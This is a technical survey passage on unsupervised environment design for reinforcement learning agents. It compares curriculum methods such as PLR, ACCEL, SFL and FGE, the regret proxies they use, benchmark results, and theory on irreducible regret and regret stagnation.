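| PLR | 0.5 | 408 | | |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL | | | 0.90 | 203 |

In the 2021 maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained ten learners per method for 250 million steps on levels with up to 25 walls, then tested them on eight other mazes. Robust PLR did slightly better than PLR even though it trained on only half of its episodes. With twice as many steps, and so about as many policy updates as PLR, it reached 0.7. In car racing, the learners trained on random closed tracks and then drove on 20 copies of Formula One circuits. On these circuits, robust PLR beat every other method in the table by a statistically significant margin.

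The number of walls strongly affected the results. With up to 50 walls, domain randomisation and all the replay methods succeeded in nearly all attempts on most test mazes after 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the domain randomisation baseline in the 2020 PAIRED experiments had only 25 walls. This may partly explain why that baseline never solved the hardest mazes.

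The same work also replaced PLR's random generator with PAIRED's. The combination beat PAIRED in both domains, scoring 0.4 in mazes and 293 in car racing, but it did no better than training on random levels without replay.

In the walking task, a simulated two-legged robot crosses ground with stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches. Eight parameters define each level. The robot loses 100 points if it falls, and an average return of 300 counts as solving the standard hard course. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ten robots per method and suspected that many of the weaker ones had learned to stand still to avoid falling.

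ACCEL started from empty rooms and nearly flat ground, while the other methods drew from the full range of levels. When ACCEL also started from the full range, it scored 0.88 in mazes and 141 in walking. Editing therefore accounts for nearly all of its lead over robust PLR in mazes but less than half in walking, where the easy start mattered more. In another maze test, replacing the edits with the same number of extra random levels lowered the solve rate from 0.79 to 0.58.

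ACCEL also did better in a maze of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than the training mazes. It succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for robust PLR, and the other methods failed. In a maze of 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL succeeded in only 8% of attempts.

ACCEL took its evolutionary approach from an earlier method, POET. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that POET trains a population of specialists, whereas ACCEL trains one generalist. ACCEL produced terrain about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulation steps. But the generalist solved only 12% of a set of extremely difficult terrains and rarely succeeded on the ones POET's specialists had mastered.

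### Later benchmarks

Replay and editing have done less well in newer tests. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on mazes and on a simulated wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. With one robot, all methods had similar average success on random solvable levels. With several robots sharing the space, neither PLR nor ACCEL beat domain randomisation. The researchers attribute these results to inaccurate regret proxies, and their own method, which selects levels by learnability, did better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by learnability.

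Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a different test for robustness. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which a policy did worst, and ran the policy on those again, because some levels rank among the worst only because of bad luck in the first run. This test is closer to the worst-case guarantee of minimax regret than an average over a few hand-designed mazes, but it covers only levels that random sampling can find.

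The broadest comparison so far is by Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 methods, five times each, on terrain defined by eight parameters. They tested each robot on four sets of levels, which gives 20 comparisons. ACCEL was the best method or not significantly worse than the best in 11 of them. Robust PLR and uniform domain randomisation met that standard in none. A simple curriculum from robotics practice met it most often, in 13 comparisons. This curriculum moves a robot to harder terrain when the robot succeeds at least half the time, and to easier terrain when the robot covers too little distance.

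The benchmark also included domain randomisation restricted to easy levels, which ACCEL's original tests had lacked. The table shows success rates for one of the robots, the Unitree Go1. The random levels are at a quarter of full difficulty, and no method was trained on any of the structured terrain types.

| Method | Random levels | Structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Uniform domain randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% |
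| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Robotics curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |

On random levels, training on easy terrain without any selection beat ACCEL. On structured terrain, ACCEL was ahead by 6.5 points, so its selection and editing seem to add something that an easy start alone does not. The methods with buffers were also at a disadvantage because they spent a fifth to a quarter of their simulation steps scoring levels rather than training.

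### How rare levels escape a random search

How likely a random search is to find a rare level depends on how many levels it draws. If a fraction q of random levels exposes a particular fault, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 10⁻⁵, or one level in 100,000, the probabilities are:

| Random levels drawn | Probability of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
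| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

These numbers are realistic for current experiments. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, a run of one billion steps on the Go1 can include about 104,000 levels. Even if all of them were new, the run would have a 35% chance of missing such a fault, and replay reduces the number of new levels. The maze experiments of 2021 drew at least 500,000 new levels per run, which gives a miss rate below 1%. But a complex simulator can contain many faults. With 20 of them, each at q = 10⁻⁵, a search of 300,000 levels would miss one on average.

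Once drawn, the level must also receive a high score and stay in the buffer long enough for the learner to train on it. A search that finds no failures shows only that failures are rare. After 300,000 random levels without a failure, a designer can be 95% confident that fewer than one level in 100,000 causes one, but this does not limit how large the regret on such a level could be.

The problem grows with the number of parameters, since interesting combinations become a smaller share of all possible ones. Rutherford and colleagues warn that in very large level spaces, random generation may rarely produce even a valid level. Editing helps when a chain of high-regret levels leads to the fault, but it can also narrow the search. In a small grid with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels and no fresh random levels with a larger buffer and 10% random levels. They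 found that the smaller buffer came to depend more heavily on the descendants of ten starting levels, and that the learner trained with it did worse on test levels.

One remedy is to make the search keep different kinds of levels. Samvelyan did this when looking for faults in an already trained football-playing policy. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells and stored high-regret situations separately according to which cell the ball was in, so that one weakness could not fill the whole archive.

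### Choosing the task and the level together

Random search becomes much less efficient when the instruction varies as well as the layout, because the two may be incompatible. For example, a robot may be told to open a red door in a building that has none. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues studied this problem in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), using grids of up to six rooms containing keys, balls, coloured squares and doors. Each task had one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The task was represented as a small state machine that moved to its next state when the learner completed a step and gave a reward of 1 at the end.

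When the program drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation spent nearly all its training on impossible pairs and learned to solve almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL scored each pair as a unit, and an impossible pair has zero regret, so the share of solvable pairs in their buffers grew to nearly 100% during training. The resulting policies did well on 150 hand-designed problems.

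The researchers then restricted each task to objects present in the level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Domain randomisation now scored about 92% on the test problems, as well as robust PLR and ACCEL, which improved by only one to three points. In this setting, their earlier advantage had come almost entirely from filtering out impossible pairs. A designer who can write a generator that mostly produces solvable problems may therefore gain little from replay.

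Picking the hardest task and the hardest level separately would not be enough, because the two may be impossible together or happen to suit the learner. Opponents and levels also need to be chosen together, because the pair with the highest regret may not combine the opponent and the level that have the highest regret on average. MAESTRO, an earlier method in Samvelyan's thesis, trains a learner for two-player games and keeps a separate buffer of high-regret levels for each opponent.

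For ACCEL, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let edits change the level, the task or both. Removing either level edits or task edits made the results much worse. Each copy normally received 7 to 10 edits. Performance fell by about 15% with three edits and about 40% with one, while 20 made little difference. ACCEL reached about the same final performance when it started from single rooms with one object and one-step tasks as when it started from random level-task pairs, so in this case editing could supply nearly all the variety that training needed.

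## Estimating regret when the best possible score is unknown

Finding the best achievable return on a level requires solving it. A shortest-path program can do this for a small maze, but no comparable program exists for a robot crossing rough ground. Researchers therefore rely on regret proxies, which are scores computed from ordinary training data.

### Substitutes for the best return

PAIRED uses the antagonist's best episode as its benchmark, which works only as well as the antagonist plays. Replay methods avoid the second learner by using a value function. This is a network, trained alongside the policy, that predicts the return still to come from what the learner has observed. Write v(o_t) for its prediction at step t. The error of a single step's prediction is

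$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(o_{t+1}) - v(o_t)$$

which is positive when the step went better than the network expected. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* builds two proxies from these predictions. Positive value loss (PVL) is

$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big)$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the inner sum looks. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the learner went on to earn minus the return the network predicted. PVL therefore averages the pleasant surprises and ignores the disappointments. The paper itself calls the estimate highly biased, because its targets depend on the current policy. A mediocre learner with an accurate value function gets few surprises, however much better another policy would do. The original version of PLR took the absolute value of the inner sum instead,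 which can favour policies with erratic results over the long run.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the target with R_max, the highest return the learner has achieved on the level so far:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-v(o_t)\big)$$

This benchmark doesn't fall when the policy gets worse. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that MaxMC needs enough attempts for R_max to approach the best return, and that it suits only tasks that give their reward at the end. R_max counts reward from the whole episode, while v(o_t) predicts only the reward still to come, so rewards collected before step t distort the difference. For tasks with frequent rewards, the original MaxMC method compares R_max with only the first prediction.

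Luck can inflate both PAIRED's estimate and MaxMC, but in MaxMC the inflation is permanent. If the best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, a single win sets R_max to 1, and the score stays near 0.9 even for a perfect policy. Samvelyan lists this kind of error, where chance makes the learner look weak, among the ways that misestimated regret can lead a generator to the wrong levels.

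### Solving every level separately

The most direct method is to train a fresh policy on each level and use its return as the benchmark. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) does this for a method called FARR. The designer sets a threshold, and a level counts as feasible if some policy can reach that return on it. The generator is rewarded for lowering the learner's return but heavily penalized for infeasible levels. FARR therefore optimizes maximin return over feasible levels rather than minimax regret, though the paper also uses the separately trained policies to compute regret for a comparison.

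One test of FARR shows how its objective differs from regret. A learner on a small platform surrounded by lava must find a hidden goal within 20 steps. It loses 1 point per step, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −15. The generator may put the goal in the lava, out of reach. The best possible score is then −15, from jumping in at once. A cautious learner that searches the platform until time runs out scores −20, so it has a regret of 5 even though the level is impossible. The regret-maximising generator mixed such levels with feasible ones. FARR removed them and obtained a better worst-case return on the feasible levels, which is what it was designed to optimise. On three simulated robots pushed by random forces, FARR also did well at every threshold, while training for regret matched it only at some.

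Training a separate policy for each level takes considerable computation. To find out which force settings were feasible for the evaluation, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies on each of 121 settings, or 847 training runs per robot. During training, they added only three random levels per round, each with its own policy. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that separate training may fail on the hardest levels, since a policy may need practice on easier ones first. The benchmark is then too low on levels where the true regret may be large.

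### One maze under each proxy

In a solvable maze that pays 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, a learner that succeeds with probability p has a true regret of 1 − p. If p is 0.2, the regret is 0.8.

An antagonist that is no better than the learner, and so also solves the maze with probability 0.2, succeeds at least once in ten episodes with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Subtracting the learner's average of 0.2 gives an expected regret estimate of about 0.69. Using a policy trained only on this maze instead gives an estimate of exactly 0.8 if the policy learns to solve the maze, and −0.2 if it never does.

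PVL and MaxMC both depend on the value function. Suppose λ is 1 and the value function predicts the same number v throughout an episode. A successful episode exceeds the prediction by 1 − v and a failed one adds nothing, so the expected PVL is p(1 − v), where p is the probability of success. MaxMC is 1 − v if the learner has ever solved the maze, and −v if it hasn't. If the prediction is accurate at v = p = 0.2, the expected PVL is 0.16, and MaxMC is 0.8 once the learner has solved the maze.

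But the network receives only the learner's observations. Many mazes look identical at the start of an episode, so the network's best prediction is the average return over all of them. The last two columns below assume that this average is 0.8 and that the prediction doesn't change during the episode.

| Learner's success rate | True regret | Antagonist, ten episodes | PVL, accurate v | MaxMC, accurate v | PVL, v = 0.8 | MaxMC, v = 0.8 |
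|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With accurate predictions, MaxMC equals the true regret on every maze that the learner has solved at least once. With the shared prediction, MaxMC gives the same score to a maze solved one time in five and a maze solved every time, and PVL ranks the mazes in the reverse order of their regret. Real value functions fall between these cases, because the learner sees more of the maze as it moves. All the proxies in the table miss the regret of 1 on the maze that the learner never solves.

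### What an error in the proxy costs

How much accuracy is enough? Let R̂(π, θ) be a proxy that is within η of the true regret for every policy and every level, and let π̂ be the policy whose largest proxy score is smallest. Then

$$\max_{\theta}\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\theta}\hat R(\hat\pi,\theta)+\eta\;\le\;\max_{\theta}\hat R(\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}},\theta)+\eta\;\le\;V+2\eta$$

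The first and last steps each swap regret and its proxy, which adds at most η, and the middle step holds because π̂ minimises the proxy's maximum. The 2η bound can't be tightened in general. For example, if two policies have largest regrets of 0.3 and 0.5 and η is 0.1, the proxy may give both a score of 0.4, and the designer may pick the worse one, whose largest regret is higher by 0.2, or 2η.

In practice, only the generator uses the proxy, while the learner maximises its return. The same bound holds at an equilibrium (π\*, Λ\*) of that game. For every level θ,

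$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^*,\theta)\;\le\;\hat R(\pi^*,\theta)+\eta\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\Lambda^*}\big[\hat R(\pi^*,\theta')\big]+\eta\;\le\;G(\pi^*,\Lambda^*)+2\eta\;\le\;V+2\eta$$

The second step holds because the generator uses only the levels with the highest score, and the last holds because π\* has the lowest expected regret on Λ\*. This version needs the proxy to be accurate on every level, but only for the final policy.

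An error that is the same everywhere has no effect, since subtracting 0.3 from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. More generally, if the proxy's errors all lie between a and b, the excess regret is at most b − a.

A proxy for regret guarantees nothing about worst-case regret without a useful bound on the proxy's error. Suppose a proxy is exact on 9,999 levels and gives 0 on one solvable level where the learner always fails. Its average error is 0.0001 and its correlation with true regret may be nearly perfect, yet choosing that level does not raise the generator's score, and the learner's worst-case regret there is 1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, η is also 1, and the bound of V + 2 rules out no possible value of regret. Searching for the highest score adds to the problem because it favours levels whose regret is overestimated over those whose regret is underestimated.

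### Testing the proxies

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC pick out useful levels in JaxNav, their wheeled-robot simulator, where walls may fill up to 60% of an 11-metre square map. They took the best policy from several PLR runs that used MaxMC, ran it on random levels, and kept 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten ranges of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the policy on each level again, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and compared the average proxy scores with the success rates.

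MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. It was unrelated to learnability, p(1 − p), which is highest for levels that the robot solves half the time. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but the scores varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often ranked as high as useful ones. The researchers suspect that the value function is to blame, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well. The maze with a shared prediction behaves in the same way. On solvable pass-or-fail levels, a score that rises with the success rate falls with regret, so it favours the wrong end of the range. The correlation test itself used one policy in one simulator, but the contents of the replay buffers point in the same direction:

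| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| All levels sampled by the researchers' method | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels selected by their method | 0.22 | 59% |

Averaged over the whole of training, levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were no more learnable than random ones, and the learners already solved most of the buffered levels. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

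To test the objective separately from its estimate, Rutherford and colleagues also tried an oracle called Perfect Regret. It scored levels by 1 − p, which is close to true regret on solvable levels, and drew only levels that a separate check had found solvable. In the single-robot task it was the only method that matched their own, both on its worst levels and on a set of difficult hand-designed maps. Regret therefore seems to be a good guide to training in this task when a program can compute it. The oracle did poorly when it also drew unsolvable levels, because 1 − p is 1 on a sealed map, where true regret is 0.

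### Sampling for Learnability

The researchers' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not estimate regret at all. In the single-robot task it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training on the results.
2. Compute each level's success rate p and keep the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train the policy for 50 updates on levels drawn uniformly from these 100, then start again.

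In the maze task, the program draws 25,000 levels, keeps 1,000 and mixes these in equal parts with new random levels during training. The other two tasks are JaxNav with four robots and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million combinations of rules and goals.

Rutherford and colleagues' worst-level test measures conditional value at risk, a policy's average success rate on its worst α% of random solvable levels. In JaxNav with one robot, SFL scored higher than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation over a wide range of α. In mazes, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random levels. It also led in XLand-Minigrid. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, SFL kept its lead in JaxNav, but the differences between methods nearly disappeared in mazes.

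A graphics processor can test thousands of levels in parallel, and the program computes no updates from them, which limits the added time. A single-robot run took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ACCEL and 84 with robust PLR. With four robots, an SFL run took 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. The extra episodes would add much more time with a slow simulator.

Further tests suggest that the score matters more than the rest of the algorithm. PLR and ACCEL both improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used PVL instead of learnability. Part of the gain comes from excluding levels that the learner always or never solves. A version of SFL that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL but still beat PLR and the other existing methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Another version approximated true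 regret by favouring the levels with the lowest success rates above zero. It matched SFL in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, so levels with high regret are not always good for training.

### Why learnability helps training but guarantees nothing

A learner cannot improve by reinforcement on a pass-or-fail level where every attempt has the same result. In the score p(1 − p), Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so the product roughly measures expected progress. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier proved that, in two simple models of learning, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The same formula appears when a policy has one parameter x and its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The derivative of p with respect to x is then p(1 − p),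 so a small change in x changes p the most at p = 0.5. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result.

As a proxy for regret, learnability is too low by

$$(1-p)-p(1-p) = (1-p)^2$$

on a solvable level. If the final policy succeeds at least 80% of the time on every solvable level, the error is at most 0.04, and so is the excess over V at equilibrium. But on a solvable level where the learner always fails, p(1 − p) is 0 while regret is 1, the maximum. Learnability gives this level the same score as a mastered one or a sealed one. Suppose the learner has mastered every level except one, which it always fails. Every level then has zero learnability, and a generator that maximises it has no reason to choose the one that matters.

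Testing each level with only a few attempts makes this blind spot larger. A level that the learner solves once in a hundred tries has a 0.90 probability of showing no success in ten attempts, which gives it a score of 0. Training on other levels may still teach the missing skill, which is presumably why SFL does well even on the random levels where it performs worst. That result is empirical and does not bound the largest regret.

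*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats learnability as a workable choice for driving simulators, where rewards mostly come from rare events such as reaching a destination or colliding. *PACE* also avoids the value function, but it scores a level by how much a provisional training update on that level changes the policy's parameters. Like learnability, this score measures learning rather than regret, so the minimax regret guarantee doesn't apply to it.

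### A better estimate from near misses

The 2026 work behind DEGen, the generator that builds a level while the learner explores it, keeps regret as the objective and changes the estimate. Suppose the environment is deterministic and v is the policy's true expected return from each state of the level. A better policy could copy the first k actions of an episode and then continue like the current one. The best return is therefore at least as high as any value reached along the way, which gives

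$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\;\ge\;\max_{k}\Big(\sum_{j<k}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^k v(s_k)\Big)-v(s_0)$$

For example, a robot may start with a 20% chance of success, reach a corridor from which it succeeds 70% of the time, and then take a wrong turn and fail. The best policy must still score at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The inequality can fail with a learned value function, because the network may overestimate the value of the corridor. Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), the practical version, compares the highest predicted return over a stretch of the episode with the return the learner then obtained, and averages over stretches of different lengths and all starting steps. An impossible level could still get a high score if the network overestimates the value of a dead end, so the program sets the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved.

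In the maze with the shared prediction of 0.8, a failed episode falls short of the prediction by 0.8 and a successful one doesn't fall short at all. If each comparison runs to the end of the episode, the expected MNA is 0.8(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This correctly ranks by regret all the mazes that the learner has solved at least once. MNA differs most from learnability when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1%, MNA is about 0.79 and learnability is about 0.01.

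*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* compared the scores over eight training runs. In ordinary mazes, MNA did better than PVL and MaxMC with both PLR and ACCEL. The difference was larger in mazes with keys, where PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC but, with MNA, was the best of the methods that draw levels at random. SFL also did poorly there. The paper suggests that the final result of an episode gives too little information about such levels. A learner that ignores keys solves most random mazes and almost never solves one that needs the key, so both kinds of maze have a learnability near zero.

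### Learning which levels are feasible

Giving unsolved levels a score of zero steers training away from impossible levels, but also from hard ones that the policy could learn to solve. Work by So and colleagues addresses this problem for tasks where a system must stay out of dangerous states, such as a car that must not hit the one in front. The return is 0 if the system stays safe and −1 if it doesn't, so the best return on any feasible level is 0. However, it isn't known in advance which levels are feasible. If nothing in the simulator is random, one safe episode proves that a level is feasible, but a failure doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because the policy may just be poor.

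Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), trains a classifier on two sources: levels on which some earlier policy stayed safe, always labelled feasible, and current episodes, labelled by their results. Let w be the share of examples for a level that come from current episodes. For a level once solved, on which the current policy is safe with probability p, the ideal classifier outputs

$$1-w(1-p)$$

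With w at one half, the output is still 0.5 even if the policy now fails every time. An infeasible level gets 0, because it never has a safe episode. A feasible level that no policy has solved also gets 0, so the classifier alone can't distinguish it from an infeasible one. FGE therefore draws training levels from the original random distribution, from a store of levels that look feasible but on which the current policy does badly, and from the region that the classifier marks as infeasible. The last source gives the learner repeated attempts at the levels that selecting by learnability would drop.

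So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other methods, including PLR, PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL and SFL, on tasks that ranged from a simple falling-object game to an aircraft simulator. FGE's policies stayed safe on over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best existing method's policies did. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover from a small gap between two platforms. FGE eventually devoted a third of its samples to the gap and learned to handle it, while the other methods spread their samples more widely. When FGE didn't explore the apparently infeasible region, its policy stayed safe on significantly fewer levels.

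The comparison counted a level as feasible if any tested method, including variants of FGE, had made it safe. The results therefore leave out any feasible level that no tested method made safe, so FGE's near-perfect safety rates are not evidence about the worst case over all feasible levels. The approach also depends on deterministic dynamics, because with random dynamics one safe episode could be luck.

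### Selecting environments that a language model writes

When each level is a program, a designer can't list the parameters in advance, but can still measure how often the learner succeeds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability this way in Craftax, a survival game with crafting, combat and several underground floors. Its system, DiCode, uses a language model to write new levels as Python code by modifying existing ones. A level is eligible for modification only if the learner succeeds on it at least 50% of the time and all its earlier offspring proved too hard. Learnability determines how likely each eligible level is to be chosen, and also which stored levels the learner replays.

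After two billion steps, DiCode's learners had a mean return of 48.55 on unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The competing methods, which included SFL and PLR, could choose only among random terrains, so most of this difference may reflect what the language model was able to change. The ablations separate the effects better:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
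| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model may change only the goal | 42.82 |
| No information about parent levels or the learner's performance | 41.12 |

Choosing parents by learnability added only about two points to the average, but it helped far more with the hardest skills. The learner defeated one late-game enemy, the gnome warrior, in 14.7% of episodes with the full system and 0.6% with random parents. For the gnome archer, the rates were 11.2% and 0.1%.

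Learnability is only meaningful if the learner is trying to do what the level requires. Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple things like eating, and without a large bonus for completing a level's goal, the learner collected those rewards and ignored the goal. Its low success rate then made the level look too hard. Chance can also inflate learnability. A level decided by a coin flip keeps a success rate of 0.5, and so the highest possible learnability, however long the learner trains on it. The paper suggests also measuring how fast the success rate changes, which would be zero for the coin flip but also for a solvable level that the learner always fails.

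## Tasks the learner cannot tell apart

Even with perfect regret estimates, a generator can keep choosing levels where the learner has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues illustrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one level and the right arm in another, but the learner cannot see it from the junction, so the two levels look identical. Reaching the goal scores 1 and taking the wrong arm scores −1.

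If the learner turns left with probability p, its expected return is 2p − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2p when it is on the right. The best possible return is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are 2(1 − p) and 2p. The larger regret is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are 1, so guessing evenly is optimal and more training cannot lower its regret.

Irreducible regret is regret that no single policy can remove. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* separates it from the rest. If U_Λ(π) is the expected return of π on levels drawn from Λ, then

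$$G(\pi,\Lambda)=\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_\Lambda(\pi')-U_\Lambda(\pi)\Big]+\min_{\pi'}G(\pi',\Lambda)$$

The part in brackets is how far π falls short of the best single policy for Λ, and training can reduce it. The last term is the irreducible regret, which depends only on Λ and the available policies. If the goal is on the left in 90% of T-mazes, always turning left has an expected regret of 0.2, the lowest possible. With an even split, the lowest possible expected regret is 1. A generator that maximises regret therefore chooses the even split, which makes guessing hardest.

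### When looking alike causes regret

Two levels can look identical without causing any irreducible regret. If their walls differ only in a corner that the learner has no reason to enter, the same route is best in both. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) examines a choice between two actions and shows that irreducible regret is positive exactly when, given everything observed so far, either action might be the better one. To avoid this regret, the learner only needs an action that is best in every level still possible, even if it can't tell which level it is in.

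Irreducible regret is also lower when the learner can gather information. Suppose a sign near the junction shows where the goal is, and walking over to read it lowers the score by 0.1. The learner can then score 0.9 on both levels, so the irreducible regret falls from 1 to 0.1.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) lists randomness as another possible cause. Under the definition of regret used here, randomness alone is not enough, because the best achievable return on a level is an average over the same random events. For example, if the learner bets on a fair coin before it is tossed, every bet has zero regret. But if the simulator's random seed counts as part of the level, each level fixes the result of the toss. The learner cannot see that result before betting, so, as in a T-maze, no bet has zero regret on every level.

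### Regret stagnation

Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, which score 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the minimax value V is 1, from the T-mazes. Two policies might both guess at the T-mazes, but one solves every ordinary maze while the other stands still in all of them. Both have a maximum regret of 1, so both are minimax regret policies, and the objective ranks them equally.

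Training does not favour the more useful policy either. Whatever the learner does at the junction, at least one T-maze has a regret of 1 or more. An ordinary maze therefore never has the highest regret, even at the start of training, so a regret-maximising generator will not show one. At equilibrium it shows each T-maze half the time, and the learner stops improving on all other mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

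Stagnation can also be partial. If the wrong arm scored 0 instead of −1, the irreducible regret of the T-mazes would be 0.5. The generator would then show ordinary mazes until the learner's regret on them fell to 0.5, at a success rate of about 44%. After that, it would gain nothing by showing them. The rule gives no incentive to reduce regret below V, which also weakens its deployment guarantee when information is hidden.

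Replacing regret with learnability does not reliably solve the problem. If the learner turns left and right equally often, a T-maze keeps the highest possible learnability, as does a level decided by a coin flip. A T-maze scores 0 only if the learner always turns the same way. Monette and colleagues extend learnability to other rewards by using the variance of the returns, which has the same weakness.

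Mixing in random levels helps more. Monette and colleagues note that replay methods tend to work best when the learner also trains on some unfiltered random levels. This keeps ordinary mazes in training but gives up robust PLR's exact equilibrium guarantee.

### Refining the solution in rounds

Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax regret guarantee and use the remaining freedom to improve the policy elsewhere. A history is everything the learner has observed and done so far in an episode. Their procedure is as follows:

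1. Solve the ordinary regret game. This gives a policy π₁ and a level distribution Λ₁.
2. Find every history that π₁ can produce on the levels Λ₁ uses, and freeze the policy's behaviour on those histories.
3. Remove those levels from the generator's options and solve the game again. The learner can change its behaviour only on histories that are not frozen.
4. Freeze the new behaviour, remove the newly used levels, and repeat until the generator has used every level.

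The result is a Bayesian level-perfect (BLP) minimax regret policy. In the maze example, the learner settles on guessing in the T-mazes during the first round. Its behavior in ordinary mazes is not frozen, because the learner can tell them apart from T-mazes at the first observation. In the second round, the generator can choose only ordinary mazes, and the learner has to solve them.

One of the paper's experiments is small enough to work out by hand. It has six levels in three pairs, and the learner cannot tell the two levels in a pair apart. The learner sees which pair it faces, chooses action A or B, and the episode ends.

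| Pair | Scores for A | Scores for B | Lowest worst-case regret | Probability of A that achieves it | Probabilities of A that minimax regret allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 and 0.7 | 0.1 and −0.7 | 0.175 | 7/8 | 2/7 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.7 and 0.1 | 0.7 and −0.1 | 0.175 | 1/8 | 0 to 5/7 |
| 3 | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third pair is a T-maze and makes V equal to 1, so any behaviour on the other pairs is acceptable if it keeps regret at or below 1. A learner that never trains on the first pair and picks A half the time has a regret of 0.7 there, four times the lowest possible value. The second round of the refinement reduces regret on the first two pairs to 0.175.

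### What the theorems prove

Theorem 4.3 covers a single round. The new policy has the same regret as the previous policy on every level already removed, because its behaviour there is frozen. Its largest regret on the remaining levels is no higher than before, because the learner could have kept the previous policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee a strict improvement, since the learner has nothing to change if the remaining levels produce only frozen histories.

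Theorem 4.4 applies this result repeatedly. Every policy in the sequence is a minimax regret policy, and its regret on the levels from each earlier round is the same as it was at the end of that round. The largest regret on the levels not yet used never rises from one round to the next.

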